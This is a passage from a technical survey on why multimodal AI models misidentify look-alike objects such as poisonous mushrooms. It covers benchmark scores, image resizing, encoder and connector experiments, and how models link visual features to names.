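*WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI, provides more recent figures for naming specific things in photos. It has 3,500 open questions about animals and plants, vehicles, products, landmarks, logos and other subjects. An answer has to be as specific as the label, so "dog" is wrong for a photo of a Bichon Frise. The team removed photos containing text that gave away the answer, which makes the test stricter than ordinary use. They also removed photos that didn't show enough to determine the answer, which makes it fairer, because wrong names can't be attributed to inadequate photos.

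In January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro answered 47.4% of the questions correctly, Claude Opus 4.5 36.8% and GPT-5.2 28.0%. These totals leave out the questions about people, which closed models often refuse to answer. On animals, plants and other natural subjects the scores were lower for all three, at about 45%, 33% and 24%. (These are F-scores, which combine accuracy with the share of attempted answers that were correct. For models that seldom decline, they are close to plain accuracy.)

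These figures are not error rates for typical photos, because Zhou and colleagues removed every question that five leading models all answered correctly and thinned out the other easy ones. All five models had failed to answer 28% of the remaining questions correctly. The low scores on nature also partly reflect replies that were too broad. Models often wrote "flower" when the question called for a particular kind, and WorldVQA counts this as wrong, just like the name of a different flower. For someone deciding whether to eat a plant, an overly broad answer is much safer than the name of a different plant.

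By July 2026 the best score had passed 50%. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the description published with the company's new model, gives these results for a variant of the test called ForceAnswer:

| Model | WorldVQA ForceAnswer, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.5% |

Claude Fable 5 missed more than four questions in ten, even though Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) described it as the most advanced widely available model when Kimi K3 came out.

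As its name suggests, ForceAnswer probably requires the model to answer even when it would otherwise decline, which can raise its score through lucky guesses. In January, GPT-5.2 left 5.4% of the questions unanswered, and getting all of those right would have raised its score to 33.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol's 41.8% is well above that, which points to real progress. Claude Opus 4.5 left 3.4% unanswered and could have reached 40.2%, slightly more than Claude Opus 4.8's 39.1%. The Opus models may therefore not have improved on this test in those six months.

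Later entries are harder to compare. The tracking site LLM Reference, in *WorldVQA* (2026), lists 53.0% for ByteDance's Seed2.1-Pro in October 2026. The highest score on that page is 58.1%, from May, and the notes to that entry list 56.0% for Kimi K2.6. That would put Kimi K2.6 five points ahead of the newer Kimi K3, so the companies probably ran the test under different conditions.

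## How fine visual detail is lost inside the model

Low scores on narrow categories partly reflect how researchers write the questions and label the photos. But a multimodal model can also lose a diagnostic feature before its language model generates any text. Resizing may blur the feature, the vision encoder may not register it, or the connector may make it harder to read. Experiments on open models suggest how large these losses are.

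### A stalk ring in LLaVA-1.5

LLaVA-1.5, from 2023, is far weaker than current models, but its design is public and researchers still use it for experiments. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) describes how the model's software pads a photo to a square and resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels. A phone photo of 4,032 by 3,024 pixels therefore shrinks by a factor of 12 in each direction. A ring on a mushroom's stalk that is 80 pixels wide in the original ends up about 6.7 pixels wide, less than half the width of a 14-pixel patch.

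A quarter of the 576 visual tokens represent only padding. Each of the other 432 covers a square of 168 by 168 original pixels, and any square that contains part of the ring also contains stalk, gills or forest floor.

A feature smaller than a patch can still affect the encoder's output. The encoder describes each patch with 1,024 numbers (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025, *Lost in Embeddings*), and a band seven pixels wide can change some of them. Finer detail is less likely to survive because each pixel of the small image replaces a block of 12 × 12 original pixels. The ragged edge of a ring or the faint lines on it disappear, and no later step can recover them from that image.

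Yu and colleagues showed how much fine detail matters by blurring the bird photos in their benchmark and testing both the visual features and the answers. At the strongest blur, the accuracy of a linear probe on Qwen2.5-VL's features fell from 85.6% to 70.5%, and the model's multiple-choice accuracy fell from 74.0% to 64.3%. InternVL3's probe accuracy fell much further, from 69.4% to 40.0%, but its multiple-choice accuracy fell only from 61.2% to 55.5%. The probe had to separate all 200 species, which takes more detail than choosing among a few listed names. InternVL3 may also have made little use of the fine detail in the sharp photos.

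Developers soon found ways around the 336-pixel limit. LLaVA-1.5-HD, a variant described in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), cuts the photo into tiles, encodes each one separately and adds a small version of the whole photo for context. It handles images of up to 672 by 448 pixels. Its successor, LLaVA-NeXT, encodes up to five views of 336 by 336 pixels, producing at most 2,880 visual tokens, according to *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026). If four of those views form a two-by-two grid, the ring is about 13 pixels wide, nearly the width of a patch.

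Taking in more pixels doesn't always produce more tokens. InternVL3.5 takes images of 448 by 448 pixels but merges each block of four tokens into one, which leaves 256. It can also split a photo into several tiles and encode each separately. Without tiling, the ring would be about 9 pixels wide, and each token would cover a larger part of the photo than in LLaVA-1.5.

### Image sizes in current models

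The leading closed models accept much larger images. According to OpenAI's developer guide, GPT-6 Astra keeps a photo's original size by default and covers it with patches of 32 by 32 pixels, up to a limit of 30,000 patches. The 4,032-pixel photo needs 11,970 (126 × 95). A cheaper setting called "high" shrinks photos to fit within 2,500 patches. GPT-4o, the older model in Kisel and colleagues' ImageNet tests, would have received the same photo at 1,024 by 768 pixels, with a ring 20 pixels wide.

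Anthropic's *Vision* gives a limit of 4,784 visual tokens for Claude 4.7 and later models and 1,568 for earlier ones. Each token covers a patch of 28 by 28 pixels. The longer side is also limited, but Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* explains that the token limit decides the final size of nearly all photos. Applying these rules to the mushroom photo gives the following sizes.

| Model and setting | Photo after resizing (pixels) | Width of the ring (pixels) | Width of the ring (patches) |
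|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 336 × 252, plus padding | 7 | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1,269 × 952 | 25 | 0.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" | 1,835 × 1,376 | 36 | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2,212 × 1,659 | 44 | 1.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 4,032 × 3,024 | 80 | 2.5 |

Google's limits are harder to compare because Google's *Media resolution* gives token counts instead of pixel sizes. Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models use about 1,120 tokens per image by default. If these were spread evenly over the photo, each would cover a square about 104 original pixels wide, somewhat wider than the ring. The highest setting doubles the token count and reduces the square to about 74 pixels. But a token can summarise several smaller patches, as in InternVL3.5, so Gemini may process the photo in more detail than these figures suggest.

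All of these are limits for developers who send images to the models directly. A chat app may shrink or compress a photo first.

With the newest models, then, resizing is a poor explanation for a missed ring in this photo. A ring 44 or 80 pixels wide is easy for a person to see. Resizing still matters when the mushroom is a small part of the picture. A ring only 15 pixels wide in the original would shrink to about 8 pixels in Claude Fable 5.2, hardly more than LLaVA-1.5 gets from the closer photo. (Cropping or zooming in can help here, and a later section covers the tests of that.)

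Larger images don't guarantee better identification. Claude Opus 4.8 can use about three times as many visual tokens as Claude Opus 4.5, but it didn't score clearly higher on WorldVQA. The two models also differ in many other ways, and some of the test photos may have been small enough to fit within both models' token limits.

### What training teaches the encoder to separate

Even if a mushroom's ring is sharp in the photo, it won't help the model tell an Amanita from a termite mushroom if the encoder gives the two nearly the same visual features. How different those features are depends on what the encoder's training rewarded.

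In contrastive training, the encoder processes a large batch of images and captions together. For image i, a common version of the training loss is

−log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ],

where sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between image i and caption j, and τ is a small constant. The fraction in brackets is the share of the total score that goes to the correct caption. Training adjusts the encoder to raise that share, which lowers the loss.

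Suppose τ = 0.01 and a photo has a similarity of 0.30 to its own caption, "*Amanita exitialis*". If the other captions in the batch are about dogs, cars and kitchens and have similarities near 0.10, the fraction is almost exactly 1 and the loss almost 0. The encoder then learns almost nothing more from the photo, even if the features reflect only a pale cap on a forest floor. If one of the other captions is instead "white termite mushroom", with a similarity of 0.29, the fraction drops to about 0.73 and the loss rises to 0.31. The encoder can reduce that loss by registering a feature that distinguishes the two mushrooms, such as the ring.

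Loose web captions seldom train a model to tell look-alikes apart. Many name only a broad category, such as "mushroom", or describe the occasion instead of the object. When two look-alikes have the same caption, training pulls both images towards the same text and therefore towards each other.

In generative training, the model learns to write the caption. For "a mushroom in the grass", the encoder needs to supply only enough information to produce those words. In reconstruction training, the model fills in hidden parts of the image or text. Much of a typical mushroom photo is grass and soil, so a ring on the stem contributes little to the score. Neither method directly trains the encoder to separate similar categories, which is how Yu and colleagues explain the weaker results of encoders that rely on them.

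Their tests covered twelve photo collections. Linear probes and image searches worked significantly better with features from EVA-CLIP, InternVL and DINOv2, which they class as contrastive, than with those from Qwen-VL (generative) and BEiT3 (reconstruction). The smaller DINOv2-B scored 8.1 points higher than the larger BEiT3-L on birds and 9.5 points higher on dogs. Contrastive features also matched the same body part across photos more reliably, while backgrounds more often caused errors with the other features.

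The comparison doesn't isolate the training method, because the encoders also learned from different data. BEiT3 learned from 36 million image-text pairs and EVA-CLIP from more than two billion. DINOv2 used no text, so its strong results provide little evidence about captions. Qwen-VL's encoder started from OpenCLIP, which was trained contrastively, so its weaker features may come from what happened afterwards. The benchmark lists the same combination of training methods for InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL, but their probe scores differ by 16 points on birds. Contrastive training probably helps, but it is unclear how much.

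Making the encoder larger helps little. Going from DINOv2-B to DINOv2-L raised average probe accuracy by 0.6 points, and the still larger DINOv2-G added another 0.3. InternVL's encoder, with six billion parameters, did no better than DINOv2-L. More web data wasn't enough either, since EVA-CLIP didn't outperform DINOv2, which learned from 142 million carefully selected images.

These small gains may understate how much model size helps. DINOv2-L already reached 91.6% on birds, which left little room to improve. Its developers also trained the smaller versions to imitate the largest one, so they gained some of its ability.

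A separate experiment shows how narrow the margins between similar categories can be. Yu and colleagues made small pixel changes to photos to disrupt an encoder's features. EVA-CLIP's accuracy fell from 89.0% to 24.9% on birds and from 93.1% to 50.8% on photos of ordinary objects and animals. An encoder trained to classify ImageNet's labelled photos lost only about 15 percentage points on the birds and 18 on the ordinary photos, so the distinctions between bird species don't have to be so fragile inside an encoder. Users' photos don't contain changes designed to cause errors, so these drops don't predict how ordinary noise affects the models' accuracy.

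### Changes at the connector

LLaVA's first training stage, alignment, trains only the connector, using images paired with short captions. Yu and colleagues trained linear probes on LLaVA's features before and after this stage. They also repeated alignment with two other kinds of text, long descriptions and fine-grained category names.

| Photos | Before the connector | After, coarse text | After, long descriptions | After, fine-grained text |
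|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 79.8% | 73.2% | 73.9% | 75.1% |
| Dogs | 81.2% | 78.1% | 78.3% | 80.7% |
| Cars | 87.6% | 83.9% | 84.3% | 85.6% |
| Food | 94.3% | 93.4% | 93.7% | 94.3% |
| Clothes | 69.9% | 67.3% | 67.4% | 67.8% |

With coarse text, accuracy fell by 3.4 points on average and by 6.6 on birds. Yu and colleagues suggest that the visual and textual feature spaces are poorly aligned and that the captions are often too broad for the objects in the photos. Fine-grained text removed about four-fifths of the loss on dogs and all of it on food, which supports the caption explanation. It removed less than a third of the loss on birds, so broad captions can't be the only cause. Some mismatched captions also remained in the fine-grained data.

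Long descriptions helped much less than category names. A caption can describe the grass, the light and the bird's pose at length without naming the species.

A lower probe score doesn't prove that the information is gone. LLaVA's connector turns the 1,024 numbers for each patch into 4,096, so it has room to keep everything. A linear probe can only add up weighted features, so it may miss a difference that the connector has encoded in a more complicated way. Other connectors do compress the data. According to the sizes Li and colleagues list, Idefics2 reduces 576 patches to 64 tokens, which hold about 40% as many numbers in total, and Qwen2.5-VL merges 576 patches into 144 tokens, which hold about 70% as many.

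Li and colleagues measured the rearrangement directly by finding each image's k nearest neighbours, the images with the most similar features, before and after the connector. They then calculated the overlap, the share of neighbours that appeared in both groups. If seven of an image's ten neighbours stay the same, the overlap is 0.7. On general photo collections, the overlap was at most 0.62 for LLaVA and around 0.5 for Idefics2, while images in Qwen2.5-VL lost nearly 90% of their neighbours.

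To check whether this reshuffling made species harder to tell apart, they counted how often the photo nearest to each one showed the same species, using the same 200 kinds of bird. For LLaVA the share fell from 8.3% before the connector to 6.2% after it, and for Idefics2 from 13.1% to 10.9%. But a connector can evidently bring out the differences between species too, since the share rose from 4.2% to 10.7% for Qwen2.5-VL, the model with the most reshuffling. This is probably because its developers trained the encoder and the connector together, whereas LLaVA's encoder stayed fixed.

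All of these shares are far below the 79.8% that a probe reached on LLaVA's features before the connector. A probe learns which features matter for species, whereas the nearest-photo test weights every feature equally, including any that reflect pose or background. The species information is present but has only a small effect on overall similarity.

To find out where in an image detail is lost, Li and colleagues trained a second network to reconstruct the encoder's features from the connector's output. The connector had kept the least recoverable detail in the patches that this network reconstructed worst. When asked for the fifth number in one photo, LLaVA wrongly answered "18", and several of the worst patches covered the part of the image that held the answer. Large reconstruction errors where the answer lay tended to go with wrong answers. The same could happen to a patch that contains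 a mushroom's ring, but the study's examples concern general questions about photos, not look-alikes.

The loss of detail in the connector may not matter much in the end. When Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the complete LLaVA models on bird photos, the model aligned with coarse text named 85.6% of the birds correctly, and the model aligned with fine-grained text named 86.3%. The fine-grained model's advantage was a little over one percentage point on cars and dogs. But most users' models have had no such extra training on one kind of object, so the loss may affect them more.

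### Which changes improve accuracy

In a February 2026 paper, Ghosh and colleagues examined the whole chain. They tested 15 open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on flowers, pets, food and a difficult selection of ImageNet photos. Each question offered five names, including the four wrong ones scored by another encoder as most similar to the photo.

The models did worse than their own encoders. Molmo scored 68.4%, while its CLIP encoder scored 86.7% by matching photos to names without a language model. Molmo therefore lost 18 points after the encoder. The loss may have occurred at the connector, or the language model may not have learned to link some names to what the objects look like. Qwen2-VL, the best of the models, was only 4.6 points behind its encoder.

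A model's general ability did not reliably predict these scores. CogVLM and the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT both averaged about 48% on general questions about images, but on the fine-grained questions CogVLM scored 77.3% and LLaVA-NeXT 58.1%. LLaVA-NeXT also did no better than the smaller LLaVA-1.5, which scored 59.3%, even though LLaVA-NeXT uses extra views of each photo. Those views may have added little because many of the photos in these collections are small.

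Ghosh and colleagues ran 22 experiments to see which parts of a model matter, most of them on models they trained with LLaVA's method. The table shows one sequence, in which each row adds a change to the row above. The last row is a finished model, included for comparison.

| Version | Fine-grained questions | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| No captioning stage | 52.8% | 39.3% |
| Captioning stage added, training only the connector | 57.9% | 41.2% |
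| Better language model (Qwen2 instead of Vicuna) | 63.0% | 48.3% |
| Better encoder (DFN-CLIP instead of CLIP) | 68.0% | 49.5% |
| Language model also trained during captioning | 73.4% | 49.9% |
| Qwen2-VL | 87.9% | 62.4% |

A better language model, a better encoder and longer training of the language model each added about five points on the fine-grained questions. The better language model helped even more on general questions. The other two changes mainly improved fine-grained identification, so developers who judge their models by general tests could easily overlook them.

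The gain from a better encoder depended on the rest of the model. DFN-CLIP added 0.1 points in a version with the older language model and no captioning stage, but 7.0 points in one with an instruction-trained Qwen2 and a captioning stage. Visual features that distinguish similar-looking objects are of little use until the later parts of the model are trained to use them.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict Yu and colleagues' finding that larger encoders add little. DFN-CLIP is larger than CLIP, but it was also trained on better-filtered data and takes slightly larger images, 378 pixels wide instead of 336. The experiments can't separate the effects of these differences, and the data may well account for more of the gain than the size does.

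Replacing Vicuna with Qwen2, a better language model, raised accuracy on pets from 45.3% to 56.6% and on food from 67.1% to 76.9%, but lowered it on flowers from 50.0% to 46.9%. The CLIP encoder alone scored 78.3% on the same flower questions.

Training the language model during captioning is called unfreezing it. LLaVA's usual method keeps the language model fixed at this stage and trains only the connector. Ghosh and colleagues trained the connector alone for the first fifth of the steps, then trained both together. Accuracy on pets rose from 59.1% to 67.3% and on flowers from 54.1% to 60.7%.

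More detailed captions didn't help, however. The LLaVA captions, such as "front panel bracket cover for suzuki", averaged 9.8 words, while an alternative set from human annotators averaged 169. Switching to the longer captions lowered fine-grained accuracy by 1.6 points on average. The short captions did slightly better even with an unfrozen language model, at 73.4% compared with 72.3%. This fits the connector experiment, where long descriptions also helped little with birds.

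The improved version was still far behind Qwen2-VL. Different instruction data explains little of that gap, because Qwen2-VL's base model scored 85.5% after fine-tuning on LLaVA's instructions. Ghosh and colleagues attribute most of the remaining 12 points to the amount of training. Qwen2-VL learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, thousands of times more than the 200 to 400 million in their captioning stage. They didn't test this explanation, and Qwen2-VL's design differs in other ways. Their LLaVA-style models kept the encoder fixed throughout, so the experiments don't show whether training it further would have helped.

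All 15 models are small by current standards. If the amount of training explains Qwen2-VL's lead, the large closed chatbots may lose less visual detail between encoder and answer than Molmo did.

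## How the model connects what it sees to a name

A multimodal model can encode the visual features that distinguish two similar objects and still give both the same name, because it hasn't learned to connect those features to the right names.

The last step of the language model shows how it can represent a feature without using it to choose a name. By then the model has turned the photo and the question into a list of numbers, h. It gives each possible next token t a score uₜ·h, where uₜ is a fixed list of weights for that token. Suppose h has only two numbers, one for the general look of a white mushroom and one for a ring. The Amanita photo gives (1.0, 0.9) and the termite-mushroom photo gives (1.0, 0.1), so a linear probe can tell them apart by the second number alone. Let the weights be (2.0, 0.1) for "Amanita" and (2.2, 0.1) for "termite". The Amanita photo scores 2.09 for "Amanita"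 and 2.29 for "termite", and the termite-mushroom photo scores 2.01 and 2.21. The model answers "termite mushroom" both times, because the ring raises both scores equally.

### Aircraft from above and skin images

Yu and colleagues looked for this pattern in two specialised collections, one with 9,114 overhead pictures of 27 types of aircraft and the other with 3,866 skin images in 48 categories. For each model, they compared a linear probe on the visual features with the model's multiple-choice answers.

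| Model | Aircraft from above, probe | Aircraft from above, multiple choice | Skin, probe | Skin, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 94.8% | 60.3% | 81.3% | 41.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 93.2% | 70.1% | 70.9% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-VL | 96.0% | 71.3% | 72.5% | 66.5% |
| InternVL3 | 88.7% | 64.1% | 69.7% | 60.8% |

The probe did better even though it had to choose among all the categories, while the model chose from a short list. On yes-or-no questions about the aircraft, Qwen3-VL scored 62.9%, where guessing would give about 50%. Yu and colleagues conclude that in specialised fields the models see well enough but can't connect what they see to the right concept, because their training data rarely include such concepts.

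The comparison is imperfect because the probe trained on labelled pictures of every aircraft type, whereas the chatbot's training may not have paired some of those types with their names. The 25-point gap may therefore combine errors on names the model never learned with errors on names it learned but failed to connect to the evidence in the picture. Fine-tuning on specialised images raised the models' scores substantially, but that doesn't separate the two problems either, because it gives the models the same kind of labelled examples that the probe had.

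On ordinary photos the order often reverses, and the model's answers are more accurate than probes on its features. Qwen3-VL chose the right aircraft variant 92.3% of the time and the right dog breed 96.3% of the time, while the probes scored 55.7% and 77.3%. The aircraft probe had the harder task, because it had to choose among all 100 variants. Yu and colleagues read the low probe scores as a sign that the visual features are the weak point here, but a model that picks the right variant so often must have useful evidence in some form.

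The skin results also vary more between models than the aircraft results. LLaVA trails its probe by about 40 points, and Qwen3-VL trails its own by only 6. LLaVA also trails its probe on dog breeds, by 12 points, but the newer models do not. The newer models seem to have learned the names of dog breeds but not those of aircraft seen from above, probably because captioned dog photos are far more common.

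### A probe that needs no labels

A fairer comparison would use a probe that isn't trained on labelled examples. *VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a matching task. The model is shown a marked point in one image, such as a bicycle's pedal, and asked which of four marked points in a second image corresponds to it, such as the pedal on a different bicycle. Some of the points have everyday names, and others, such as the joint between two tubes of the frame, do not. The probe compares the model's internal features for the marked regions and chooses the most similar pair. The paper also reports similar tests with shapes and faces.

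| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | Best written answer | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Object parts with a name | 65.3% | 68.6% |
| Object parts without a name | 47.9% | 61.6% |
| Common shapes | 99.9% | 100% |
| Invented shapes | 57.1% | 86.1% |
| Celebrities the model recognises | 85.2% | 92.8% |
| Unknown faces | 65.7% | 74.1% |

The model therefore has evidence that it doesn't use, and it has more of this evidence where no name exists. The probe has a small advantage because the figures come from whichever layer of the network worked best. InternVL3.5, a small model with two billion parameters, showed the opposite pattern on object parts, but it could barely do the task.

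Asking Qwen3-VL to reason step by step lowered its score on the invented shapes from 57.1% to 37.7%. It described the shapes in words, often incorrectly. When Shahgir and colleagues taught models arbitrary names for the shapes, much of the gap closed. Training models directly on the matching task worked even better, so a model can also learn to compare images without describing them in words.

Although the result concerns matching points rather than naming species, it suggests that a model with no name for a mushroom may fall back on a description such as "white cap, slender stalk", which fits the look-alike equally well.

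Yu and colleagues tested the link from names to images by asking models that can draw to generate pictures from the names of birds and aircraft. They then used linear probes to check whether the pictures fell into the right categories. For the open model BAGEL, accuracy was 82.4% on real bird photos and 36.6% on its own bird pictures. For aircraft, it was 53.7% on real photos and 13.3% on generated pictures. The generated pictures often lacked the features that define the category. Poor drawing skill could explain part of the drop, but the results are consistent with the idea that these models associate little visual detail with specific names.

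### Rare names and the training data

The view that training data are the main cause goes back to Zhang and colleagues in 2024. They found that multimodal models classified photos far less accurately than their own encoders, and examined possible reasons. Rewording the question changed accuracy on ImageNet by about three points at most. Shortening the list of names narrowed the gap between LLaVA-1.5 and its encoder from 46 points with 100 names to 6 with two. Scoring every name on the list by its token probability, with a correction for names that are likely whatever the photo shows, brought LLaVA-1.5 to 47.6%, still far below the 77.1% that a probe on its last layer reached.

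The model's accuracy tracked how often a category's name occurred in the training data. LLaVA-1.5 was right 82.7% of the time on ImageNet categories with more than 10,000 occurrences and 3.0% of the time on those with fewer than ten. The rank correlation between frequency and accuracy was 0.76, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly. The encoder's accuracy showed no such pattern, so the rare categories weren't simply harder to see.

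Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on ImageNet's labelled photos. Its accuracy rose to 85.7%, about the same as the encoder's after similar training, and the link with frequency disappeared. They needed to train only the connector. This suggests that the language model could already write most of the names, and that what it lacked was a translation of the visual features that led to them. (The connector can also lose detail, as the previous section described, but evidently not enough to prevent this.)

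Fine-tuning on captions that contained the object's name also worked, with 92.0% accuracy on flowers and 85.4% on cars, compared with 97.6% and 90.4% for plain question-and-answer examples.

Later work supports the importance of data but suggests a less simple explanation. Yu and colleagues asked LLaVA yes-or-no questions about 200 kinds of bird, pairing each photo once with the right name and once with another bird's. Accuracy ranged from nearly 90% for some species to about 30% for others. Since guessing would give 50%, the worst results suggest that the model actively confuses some species, rejecting the right name and accepting a wrong one. Some of the variation is chance, because each species has only a few dozen photos. In similar tests, the accuracy of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also varied across categories.

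LLaVA did well on every species after it was fine-tuned with the same number of photos of each, so none of the birds was too hard to learn. But Yu and colleagues found almost none of these bird names in LLaVA's original training data, so frequency there can't explain why it already recognised some birds and not others. They attribute the difference mainly to the language model, which had been trained on more text about some species than others before it was given any images. The encoder may also contribute, since it was trained on a separate set of captions.

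The gains that Ghosh and colleagues got from a better language model also point to that part. Every version they trained already answered in the correct format, so the improvement probably came from what the better model had learned about the names it could choose from. A better encoder also helped. The evidence therefore best fits a broad sense of "training data" that includes all the data used to train the separate parts before developers joined them, as well as the paired photos and names used afterwards.

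### Sorting failures by cause

People often ask for more than a name, such as where an insect lives or whether a mushroom is poisonous. To answer, the model has to recognise the subject and then recall a fact about it. In July 2026 Vo and colleagues proposed an attribution tree for such questions, a series of tests that sorts each failure by the step where it occurs. They applied it to four open models with 2,116 questions about plants and animals and 4,863 about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings. They had removed every question that any of the models could answer from a blank white image.

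The first question in the tree is whether the model recognises the subject, which is the yes-or-no check described in the first section. If the model fails this check, the next question is whether the image was too degraded. The original photos were mostly clear, so the degraded group consists of images that Vo and colleagues damaged on purpose. They kept as many of these as there were unrecognised subjects, so the experiment can't show how often poor photos cause failures in everyday use.

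If the model does recognise the subject, the next step in the tree is to check whether it answers the factual question correctly. One model, for example, accepted that a photo showed a pale tussock moth but placed the moth's native range on the East Coast of North America instead of in Europe and Asia. After a wrong answer, the model gets the question again with the subject's name included and the photo still attached. If it then answers correctly, it had the fact but failed to recall it from the photo. If the answer is still wrong, the fact is classed as unknown to the model.

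The ranges below cover the four models and leave out the artificially damaged images.

| Outcome | Plants and animals | Celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Subject not recognised | 6.4–26.4% | 9.2–22.7% |
| Right only after the subject is named | 13.0–21.3% | 14.4–21.0% |
| Wrong even after the subject is named | 50.7–63.8% | 36.8–37.7% |
| Right answer, best model | 20.8% | 34.9% |

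Missing facts are the largest group, which partly reflects the questions. Few people know the height range of a sweet cherry tree either.

The second row is hardest to interpret for look-alikes. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that a model may pass the recognition check with too coarse an idea of the subject. For example, it can pass without being able to tell a species from its closest relatives. Naming the species in the follow-up question then identifies it for the model as well as prompting the fact, so some of the 13% to 21% are probably failures of identification.

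They next tried to predict the type of failure before the model had written anything, using small classifiers trained on its internal features. The prediction then selected a remedy, which GPT-5 carried out:

- If the image seemed too degraded, GPT-5 generated a cleaner version.
- If the subject seemed unknown, GPT-5 named and briefly described it.
- If the model seemed unable to recall a fact, GPT-5 put the name that the model itself had given into the question.
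- If the fact seemed unknown, GPT-5 supplied evidence about it.

When the original model then answered again, accuracy rose by between 30.8 and 39.3 percentage points. On plants and animals, for instance, Qwen3-VL went from 6.3% to 45.6% and Gemma 3 from 10.1% to 46.6%.

The figures compare help with no help, so it is uncertain how much of that gain comes from choosing the right remedy. In most cases, the largest part of the gain came from questions where GPT-5, a much stronger model, supplied factual evidence. The classifiers detected the artificial damage very well, but were barely better than chance at telling a fact the model didn't know from one it couldn't recall.

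Two of the remedies need care in fine-grained identification. If blur has removed the ring from a mushroom's stalk, an image generator can't recover it and can only draw something plausible. And asking GPT-5 for the name amounts to using a better identifier, which helps only if GPT-5 can tell the look-alikes apart. (A later section covers looking things up in outside references.)

### Recognition that comes too late

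A model can recognise the subject of a photo and still fail to produce a fact it has learned about that subject. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) traced one cause to the order of steps inside the network. A language model passes its tokens through a stack of layers. When a question contains a name such as "Perito Moreno Glacier", the early layers retrieve facts linked to the name and later layers use them to build the answer. In models such as LLaVA, the visual tokens don't represent a recognisable glacier until the middle layers, after they have passed the layers that retrieve the facts.

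Venhoff and colleagues first asked each model what an image showed and discarded the cases it got wrong. They then compared its answers to factual questions about the image with those of the original language model, which received the name in text. Eleven of the 14 multimodal models did worse with the image. LLaVA-1.5 with seven billion parameters scored 19%, compared with 30% for its language model. GPT-4o scored 73% with images and 77% with text, and Gemma 3 did no worse with images than with text.

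Results from linear probes on each layer fit this explanation. In three LLaVA-style models, the probes identified the subject poorly in the early layers and much better from the middle layers onwards. In Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL, which had far more training on images and text together, the probes did well from the first layers.

The strongest evidence that late recognition causes errors comes from an experiment by Venhoff and colleagues. They took questions that a LLaVA-style model got wrong but its language model got right. They recorded the outputs of the language model's early layers while processing the name, then copied them into the multimodal model. This corrected 35% of the wrong answers on average. Copying the same outputs to random positions corrected 16%, so position mattered. Most of the errors remained, so late recognition explains only part of the problem, even in these older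 models.

The idea came from research on text. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) examined questions that require two steps, such as finding the inventor of something and then the inventor's mother. It found that language models usually work out the intermediate answer in lower layers and use it in upper ones. If a model works out the intermediate answer too late, the remaining layers may not contain the second fact. Feeding the later result back into earlier layers often corrected the answer.

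Recent text models still have trouble combining two facts from memory when they can't write out their reasoning. In *ImplicitHop* (2026), DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models did this correctly only 37% to 64% of the time with reasoning switched off, although they knew each fact separately. Better vision alone would not remove this difficulty.

It can help if the model writes down the object's name first, because the name then passes through the early layers as text. When Venhoff and colleagues asked models to reason step by step, Pixtral Large's score rose from 56% to 71%, almost as high as its language model's. The score of the small LLaVA-1.5 slipped from 19% to 18%.

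If someone sends a photo of a mushroom and asks only whether it is safe to eat, a model that answers without first writing the mushroom's name may miss a fact it would otherwise have recalled. But these tests included only correctly identified subjects. If the model writes "termite mushroom" under a photo of an Amanita, it will recall accurate facts about the wrong species.

### Adding narrow categories to the training data

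Developers can teach a model missing names by adding labelled photos, but the timing matters. Yu and colleagues trained a version of InternVL first on general instructions and then on fine-grained photos. The model learned to name birds and aircraft but lost much of its ability to read documents, charts and diagrams. When they mixed the two kinds of data equally during instruction training, the model largely kept its general skills.

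| Instruction training | Documents (DocVQA) | Charts (ChartQA) | Diagrams (AI2D) | Naming birds | Naming aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General data only | 42.4% | 27.4% | 65.3% | not reported | not reported |
| General data, then fine-grained data | 20.4% | 13.5% | 48.7% | 83.3% | 68.4% |
| Both mixed together | 41.1% | 26.8% | 65.0% | 83.8% | 66.0% |

Zhang and colleagues had seen the same pattern with LLaVA-1.5. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about objects in ImageNet photos without naming the objects, for example asking for the native region of the animal in a photo of a guinea pig. LLaVA-1.5 answered 38.0% correctly. Fine-tuning on ImageNet labels alone lowered this to 30.6%, even though the model had learned to recognise the objects. Fine-tuning on a mixture of those labels and LLaVA's usual instructions raised it to 49.8%. The original model scored 55.9% when given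 the correct name, so fine-tuning on the mixture produced about two-thirds of the improvement that came from supplying the name.

Both experiments tested categories that the added photos covered. A developer who adds photos of 200 bird species can expect better answers about those species, but the results give little reason to expect the same for a species left out.

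## Whether the model inspects the features that decide the answer

A model that has learned the names of two look-alikes can still choose between them by general appearance instead of the feature that distinguishes them. To use that feature, the model must be able to detect it in the photo, and what it detects must affect the name it gives.

### Questions about a single feature

Besides asking for species, Yu and colleagues asked models about single features of the same 200 kinds of bird, with questions such as "What is the wing color of the bird?" The options covered every possible value of the feature. InternVL3 was right 84.6% of the time about eye colour but averaged only 47.4% over the 16 colour questions. It averaged 50.1% on patterns and 31.0% on shapes, and got tail shape right only 10.4% of the time.

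| Feature | InternVL3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye colour | 84.6% | 59.6% | 50.1% |
| All colours, average | 47.4% | 47.2% | 61.2% |
| Patterns, average | 50.1% | 56.1% | 65.0% |
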